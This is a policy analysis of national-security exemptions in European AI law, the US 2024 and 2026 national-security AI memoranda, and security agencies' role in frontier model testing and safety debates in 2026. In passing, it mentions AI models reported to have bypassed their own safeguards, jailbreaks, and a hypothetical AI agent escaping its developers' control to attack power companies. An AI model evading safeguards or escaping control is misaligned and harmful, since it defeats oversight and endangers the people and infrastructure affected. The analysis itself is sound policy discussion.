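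An intelligence service that buys a commercial model benefits from the civilian rules without following them, because the company has already documented and tested the model for its other customers. But those tests may be a poor guide to how the model performs on intercepted messages in a foreign dialect. If the company builds a separate version only for the army, even that benefit may disappear. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems but does not mention the models inside them, so lawyers could argue over whether the developer's duties cover a model that no civilian uses.

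The boundary is hardest to draw between intelligence services and the police. Under the court's definition, terrorism can threaten national security, but police investigate it too. Verfassungsblog explains that the court tries to separate national security, which concerns a serious threat that is present or foreseeable, from public security, which concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A company selling a program can't know which kind of threat its customer will face next year.

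### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September (Council of Europe, explanatory report, 2024). The treaty has two exemptions for security agencies. Article 3(2) does not require states to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty entirely, without that condition.

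The organisation's founding statute of 1949 already excludes defence from its work, so nobody had to argue for the defence clause. The negotiators chose to add the national-security clause, but published accounts do not make clear which governments asked for it. Vogiatzoglou attributes it to the same political will that produced the exemption in the AI Act.

In September 2023, while governments were still negotiating the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a conference of non-governmental organisations that advises the Council (CINGO) opposed the proposed national-security limits on the treaty. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights is the basis of all the Council's work and that every member has to ratify it. The human rights convention applies to national security too.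 Governments can restrict some rights for security reasons, but they have to justify the restriction in court. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) later criticised Article 3(2) of the AI convention as a "blanket exemption" that covers private companies as well as the state.

The condition in Article 3(2) adds little for European states, which must obey human rights law anyway. It might matter more for countries outside Europe that join. The treaty also doesn't fill the gap in EU law. The EU's 2025 proposal to join the treaty (on EU Monitor) names the AI Act as the main law for implementing it, and notes that both the treaty and the Act exclude national security.

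### The American rulebook of 2024

The United States tried giving its security agencies a separate set of AI rules. On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), ordering these agencies to adopt AI quickly but with protections for safety and civil liberties. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules. Every federal use of AI was to come under either this framework or the rules for civilian agencies.

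The framework forbade agencies to use AI in order to:

- track people solely because they exercise their legal rights
- unlawfully restrict free speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people for traits such as race, sex or religion
- infer people's emotions, except for a lawful reason such as the health of consenting staff
- infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
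- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervisors
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis that rests only on AI without a clear warning
- remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Two of the nine bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The ban on casualty estimates allowed them under a condition that a careful military could meet. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The framework fell well short of what critics of the European exemptions want, but it set limits on intelligence work that the EU Act does not cover.

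For risky but permitted uses, such as identifying a suspected terrorist, an agency had to compare the benefits with the dangers, test the system in realistic conditions and keep people responsible for the decisions. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions, but not the nine bans, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year.

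### What the 2026 memorandum changed

President Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". A separate executive order that month dealt with testing companies' frontier models.

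| Subject | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine specific ones | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky uses | Written assessment, realistic testing, human oversight | Testing and "controllable" systems, with details to follow |
| Responsibility | Named officials, privacy officers and an AI board in each agency | Commanders and heads of agencies |
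| Safety tests of companies' models | Voluntary tests led by a civilian institute, with classified tests by other agencies | Test methods that the defence and intelligence agencies write |
| Suppliers | No general rule about their own limits | No company may be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval |

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen disagree about how much changed under the memorandum. Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change because both presidents made people in the chain of command responsible for AI. But he doubts that the public will trust Trump's White House to apply the rules. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, gives more weight to the transfer of testing from a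 civilian body to the security agencies. He also notes that the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance but does not settle who decides what is unlawful.

The privacy group EPIC is more critical, objecting in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump put nothing in place of the old framework to protect people's rights. The general principles are much the same in both documents, and Horowitz is right about those. But EPIC is right about the detail, which an analyst needs to decide whether a particular use of AI is allowed. For example, a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't prohibit any surveillance that was already legal.

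The government may yet restore some of the detail. Trump gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, but no public version seems to have followed. He also ordered a classified annex. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) points out that outsiders will find it hard to judge the new rules on human oversight if the operational details stay secret. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, so ending the ban on removing them does not by itself reverse American policy.

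Trump's memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly break its policies. This rule favours the Pentagon and is aimed mainly at Anthropic, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reported that this would let the National Security Agency keep using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

### A rule that officials can waive

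Like the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security has made its AI rules easier to bypass. Its internal AI policy covers its intelligence offices and national security systems, and much civilian work such as immigration enforcement. A revision to the policy that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans. The officer must consult other officials and record the reasons, and cannot override the law or government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

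The 2024 framework did not let chief AI officers waive bans, but the Department of Homeland Security's updated AI policy allows waivers. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the waivers have no expiry date and that nobody has to tell Congress or the public about them. The policy still bans improper large-scale surveillance. In the month it took effect, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said its usual AI rules would apply, and there is no public evidence that it has used a waiver.

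### The case for exemptions

Defenders of exemptions first argue that an intelligence service that registered its AI systems with a regulator would reveal its capabilities to foreign spies, and that even a description of the training data might show whom it watches. This is a good reason to keep such systems out of a public register, but a weak reason to exempt them from all outside rules. The EU AI Act already lets police register some systems in a non-public section, and the American framework allowed classified annexes to its published lists. Defenders would have a better case if they could show that regulators with security clearance had leaked secrets or delayed urgent operations, but a long record of such regulators keeping secrets would weaken it.

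The governments also argue that the EU has no power over national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites that article. The argument is sound for what a government does with its own staff and software, but the 2020 ruling makes it doubtful for private suppliers, and Vogiatzoglou thinks Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with the court's reading of the treaties. The governments' fight for the clause suggests that the treaty did not already exclude everything they wanted, though they may have wanted to avoid years of lawsuits. Only a new judgment can settle the point, and nobody has yet brought a suitable case to the court.

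The third argument is that other rules and overseers already exist. For military systems, recital 24 calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). Intelligence services answer to national courts and parliamentary committees, and EU data protection law still applies when they use personal data that private companies collected. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because constitutions protect people's rights anyway. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, replied that such oversight usually begins only after someone has been harmed, and that the people affected may be unable to complain. Defenders of the exemptions could answer her with cases in which an overseer had stopped or changed a secret AI system before anyone used it.

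### The case against

Critics object first that the law is strictest where the danger is smaller. The EU AI Act imposes duties on a bank that uses AI to decide on loans but none on an army that uses it to identify targets. The Biden administration's 2024 framework supports their claim about the danger, since the government's own security officials listed casualty estimates and nuclear decisions among the uses that needed a ban or strict conditions. But a dangerous use can be tightly controlled without the Act, as nuclear weapons are. Critics would have to show that exempt systems fail more often or more seriously than similar systems under the Act. Secrecy hides most of the evidence, which makes the agencies' claim that their systems are safe equally hard to check. Even a published count of errors, like the count of waivers that the 2024 framework required, would help both sides.

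The other fear is that governments will apply the term "national security" too broadly. The EU court has defined it, but in words that overlap heavily with its definition of public security. EUobserver's *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an opinion article, nonetheless argues that the term has no agreed definition and so invites abuse. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could use AI to watch climate protests by calling them a security concern. European governments have also cited national security to defend the use of Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a person's phone.

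In 2025 Hungary made taking part in Pride marches a crime and used facial recognition against protesters, which may break the EU AI Act's ban on live identification in public places. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not claimed the national-security exemption, though civil liberties groups feared that it easily could. The best-known suspected breach of the Act therefore can't yet be attributed to the exemption. The critics' prediction would come true if a government used the exemption to defend ordinary policing and the courts allowed it. A refusal by the courts would be good evidence for the defenders' view that the exemption has limits.

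Current evidence suggests that the exemption matters least for commercial products. Few security agencies can afford to build advanced models alone, and a company that also sells to civilians has to follow the Act anyway. Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would often find it worthwhile to build a separate version just to avoid the rules. The exemption matters most for weapons and foreign intelligence, where the system may have no civilian version and the people it affects may live outside the EU.

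A separate rulebook could cover national-security uses of AI without exposing secrets, but the American one lasted only 19 months because a new president could cancel it with a signature. Nguyen wants Congress to write the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Defence and intelligence agencies could then ask congressional committees for exemptions from that law too.

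## Defence and intelligence officials in the debate over frontier AI safety rules

Security agencies lose little from safety rules that bind only AI companies, but they still care what the rules contain because they buy frontier models, defend the country against people who misuse them, and want American models to stay ahead of China's. In 2026, American security officials sought early access to new models and more control over testing them, and publicly opposed slowing model development.

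### What the agencies want from commercial models

The armed forces want the newest models quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI, according to MeriTalk. Before the platform opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI. A rule that held back new models would also keep them from these users, unless the government received them early.

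Defence and intelligence agencies have a reason to want rules because they defend the country. Anthropic said its Mythos model could exploit software weaknesses at an unprecedented pace, and gave it only to a controlled group of companies, as Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that officials worried attackers would use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks.

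The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American systems, has mixed interests. If a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency can have it fixed, or keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. Either way, the NSA gains by seeing models first. Early review would give agencies time to look for offensive and defensive uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

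Rivalry with China makes officials reluctant to slow AI companies down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The rivalry is also a reason to strengthen defences. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, wrote that China might be closer to having a model like Mythos than many American policymakers hope. If he is right, keeping American models away from hackers would protect hospitals only briefly.

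### An order withdrawn and rewritten

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. His July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race with China that American companies would win if the government removed barriers, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

Mythos led the administration to reconsider this policy. In early May 2026 it was reportedly considering an executive order to make companies submit their models for review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The order Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have made the review voluntary. Companies would let the government study new models for up to 90 days before release, and the NSA would carry out classified evaluations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on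 AI security*. Some companies wanted the review period limited to 14 days.

Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to risk that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR cited reports that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, also raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

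On 2 June Trump signed a shorter version in private. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary procedure. A company that has nearly finished a model can ask whether the model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark. The company can then let the government study a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government choose together. These partners might include a bank or a power company, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before the public gets access.

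This procedure does not allow the government to forbid a release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, which shortened the review by two-thirds and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle" over delay but "lost the war". Companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. The main result for the security agencies was that the NSA kept its central role.

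### Whether fear of hacking changed minds

The order's contents suggest that fear of hacking mattered a great deal. The benchmark measures only a model's cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing dangerous biological viruses but poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The order also created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to find software flaws and distribute fixes. By July the administration had set up a group through which AI developers and essential services could share what they found.

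Klare gives other reasons for the change, including AI models that had bypassed their own safeguards and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These reasons help to explain the security memorandum, issued three days after the order and aimed partly at suppliers who set their own limits, but they explain much less about a clearinghouse for software repairs.

The most visible advocates were White House and Treasury officials, not defence or intelligence officials. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the order as a win for White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both pushed for security to count for more in judging models. Banks were also worried about what Mythos could do, which may be why the Treasury played such a large part in a policy about hacking.

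Fear of hacking led officials to favour closer inspection of that narrow danger, but not to support general safety rules. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

### The testing centre and the NSA

The government already had a body that tested frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its work changed less than its name, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security".

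On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed work in classified settings. The centre could therefore already do much of what the June order assigned to others. The White House had the announcement removed from the department's website within weeks.

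The centre lost more influence after Trump signed the order. Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Some people in the administration were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping the centre's powers, and Sacks warned that too much testing by anyone could slow the release of new models.

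| | Commerce Department's centre | Process under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements with companies | Executive order, voluntary for companies |
| Who decides | The centre's director | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| What it tests for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Who sees the results | The public saw some until June 2026 | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
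| Power to stop a release | None | None |

There was a technical argument for giving the NSA a larger role. A former federal official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies to examine a model and now felt ready to do it themselves. But moving the work into classified channels has a political drawback. Members of Congress who want to write a safety law need evidence that models are dangerous, and they can use public test results in a debate more easily than a secret briefing.

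The centre was also weak before the order. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings. In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The administration then imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had only a marginal part in these decisions, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline. Transformer names Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders among the people who fought over the Anthropic decision, but no general or intelligence chief.

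The export controls show that the administration could impose a binding limit on a frontier model when it wanted to. It used existing powers in a single case, without a general rule that other companies could read in advance.

By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

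### How officials answered the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed calls for slower development. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He also urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause.

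Stanley rejected a slowdown the same day, a few hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States. He accepted that AI carried risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He said American companies were ahead and the Pentagon wanted to use their commercial dominance for its own purposes. Clayton had made a similar argument on CNBC that month. KUNR reported that he called AI a national security issue but said that other countries were still developing it and that no American should think a pause was a good strategy.

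Stanley and Clayton both had a sound objection to a pause by the United States alone. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones continued, the Pentagon could lose an advantage it had planned around. This objection does not apply to Sanders's other proposal, an agreement that would also bind China. To reject that, officials would have to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat without being caught. Intelligence services could make a serious case that cheating would go undetected, since they would struggle to find a hidden training run, but neither man relied on that argument in these remarks.

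Their remarks are also weak evidence of what the agencies think privately. Trump had already dismissed opposition to AI as a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that restrictions would help China. Officials he can remove were unlikely to contradict him in public two weeks after Amodei's essay. Stanley also runs the platform that brings frontier models to the Pentagon, so a slowdown would affect his programme.

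Some retired officials have called for much stricter limits on AI than serving ones have. Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed it too. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

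A country could in principle adopt this ban and keep improving the tools that soldiers use now, so Mullen and Stanley disagree less than they seem to. The hard part would be deciding where ordinary progress ends and superintelligence begins. Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 requires agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", which makes the terms harder to follow.

Mullen left office long before the current models existed. He signed with years of experience weighing military risks, but without access to recent intelligence. Senators faced much the same problem in 1999, when retired defence secretaries opposed the test ban and serving chiefs supported it. In the AI case, the retired officers are asking for the limit.

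### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump put Clayton in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to advise them on AI's risks and how the federal government should respond.

The force includes more people than the four officials in Trump's announcement. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

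The force held its first meeting on 15 October and divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* gives the main assignments:

| Task | Leader | Usual job |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |
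| Carrying out the companies' White House accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence and national cyber director |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Investor and outside adviser |

Security officials lead the work on incidents and share control of the accord. Investors and former technology executives are also well represented. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was Uber's chief business officer, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Michael works at the Pentagon, but he could judge a proposal as either a defence official or a former technology executive.

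Michael has been assigned to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. His department needs these warnings because soldiers may be relying on the affected model, but it also buys from the laboratories and has shut one of them out of defence contracts. A company might hesitate to report an embarrassing fault to a large customer, especially after the Anthropic dispute. A legal duty to report would remove the choice, and having a civilian office receive the reports could make honest reporting less risky for companies.

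The force has no enforcement powers. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force will also advise on legislation, with the aim of promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

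By early December Clayton's group had met the companies to discuss outside audits under the accord. The group's report should be ready around 12 February 2027, if the 120 days run from the first meeting. Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer were unimpressed. Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

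### Should an intelligence chief lead AI policy?

One argument for Clayton's leadership is his access to secret reports. Foreign governments do not publish what their hackers can do with AI, and an official without such access can misjudge how urgent a danger is. The intelligence agencies also wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Another argument is that presidents and chiefs of staff could ignore the testing centre, even though it had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but are less likely to ignore the director of national intelligence.

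Clayton also has personal qualifications. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he has pointed to its methods and the Federal Reserve's as models for managing AI risk. Gold reported in October that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. These are reasons to choose Clayton for the job, but his successor as intelligence director may have no regulatory experience.

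The most serious objection is that Clayton's analysts could face pressure over their estimates of how close Chinese laboratories are to American ones. The force's policy depends heavily on those estimates. If the analysts found that China was further behind than officials had assumed, the case against slowing down would be weaker, and their own director has made that case on television. Analysts can resist such pressure, as they did in 2019 when they contradicted Trump over Iran. Still, it would be safer if someone else ran the policy, or if Congress received the estimates directly.

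Secrecy is another drawback. The Commerce Department's centre could share its findings with outside researchers, who might notice a mistake in a test, but few of them can check a classified benchmark. Defenders of secrecy can argue that publishing exactly which models are best at hacking would help criminals choose one. That justifies withholding some details, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive information about models in government systems would make those systems a target for theft.

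An intelligence chief may also pay too little attention to dangers that do not come from an enemy. A model that gives bad medical advice, or that its developers cannot control, can do harm without a foreign attacker. The force has assigned some of this work to other agencies, with the Labor Department handling the effects on jobs. Whether the remaining risks get proper attention will depend a good deal on Sacks's study.

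### The channel to Beijing

Bessent, whose duties are mainly economic, did much of the groundwork for AI diplomacy with China and announced the November understanding on human control of military AI. On 25 September, after the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

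The agencies did not need to give up any programme for the channel to exist, but it would be hard to operate without them. Suppose China reported that an AI agent had escaped its developers' control and was attacking American power companies. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether this was an accident, as China claimed, or a deliberate attack, and most of the evidence would come from the NSA. American warnings to China would depend on companies telling the US government about accidents in time, which is the problem Michael's committee is working on. A dialogue led by the Treasury might start more easily than one between intelligence agencies, but it could fail at the first serious incident if the agencies had no part in it.

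### Britain's Security Institute

The British government moved its AI testing body closer to the security agencies in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also planned for the institute to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

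The institute's links to intelligence agencies and the government now include senior staff as well as formal ties. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

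Neither the British institute nor the American centre can order a company to change a model, but the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. Companies choose what to include in these documents, so they are an imperfect measure of the two bodies' work.

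The British case weakens the argument that security agencies can only take part in testing if the results stay secret. It also suggests that money and the prime minister's attention matter more than whether the institute has "safety" in its name. The choice was easier for Britain because most of the leading laboratories are American, so a strict British test threatens fewer domestic companies. The institute is influential but still depends on companies to cooperate.

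### Who holds back binding rules?

The public record mostly shows US security agencies, or officials who shared their concerns, asking for more inspection in response to the 2026 AI safety proposals, rather than trying to weaken them. This suggests that the agencies were not the main obstacle to binding safety rules in the United States.

| Possible obstacle | Actions against binding rules | Actions for more oversight |
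|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Called off the May order and signed one that does not authorise mandatory licensing | Signed the June order, and his administration restricted two Anthropic models |
| AI companies and investors | Some wanted a 14-day review, and Sacks reportedly objected to the May draft | OpenAI defended the testing centre, and three laboratory heads backed slower development |
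| Security agencies | Stanley and Clayton rejected a slowdown | Intelligence agencies sought a larger part in testing, and the NSA wants to see every model |
| Congress | Passed no general safety law | Members proposed bills on testing and on a pause |

The most useful evidence is the May draft, which already assigned classified evaluations to the NSA and allowed a review three times as long as the one Trump eventually approved. After technology executives complained, Trump objected to the draft because of the companies' lead over China. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon or the intelligence services asked for the shorter review. They may have done so privately, and their written comments on the draft would show whether they did.

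Industry's part is harder to judge because the companies disagreed with one another and some changed their position within months. When Altman and Amodei called for slower development in September, Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that a company can slow itself down, but one that does so alone risks losing customers to its rivals, a common reason for wanting a rule that applies to everyone.

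Trump and Clayton both cite competition with China as their reason, so its influence is difficult to separate from that of their own preferences. The European Union faced the same competitor and still adopted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. However, its leaders had fewer frontier companies to protect and no plan to lead the world in military AI. China's progress makes it harder, but not impossible, for an American president to adopt binding rules.

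The agencies may still have made binding rules less likely without opposing them. A voluntary scheme gave them much of what they wanted, so they had little reason to ask Congress for a law. Moving tests into classified channels deprived other supporters of public evidence. Clayton and Stanley, by speaking against slowing down, gave politicians who disliked all regulation a respectable argument.

If a major developer refused to show the NSA its next model, the agency would need a legal right to see it, and intelligence officials might become the strongest supporters of mandatory testing, at least for hacking. The force's report in February will give an earlier indication of whether the agencies support binding rules. If Clayton and Michael recommend a legal duty to report breaches and Trump rejects it, it will be difficult to blame the agencies for the lack of one. If Michael's committee recommends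 only voluntary notices, although the charter asks it to consider a legal duty, that will be the first direct evidence that the Pentagon holds back binding rules.
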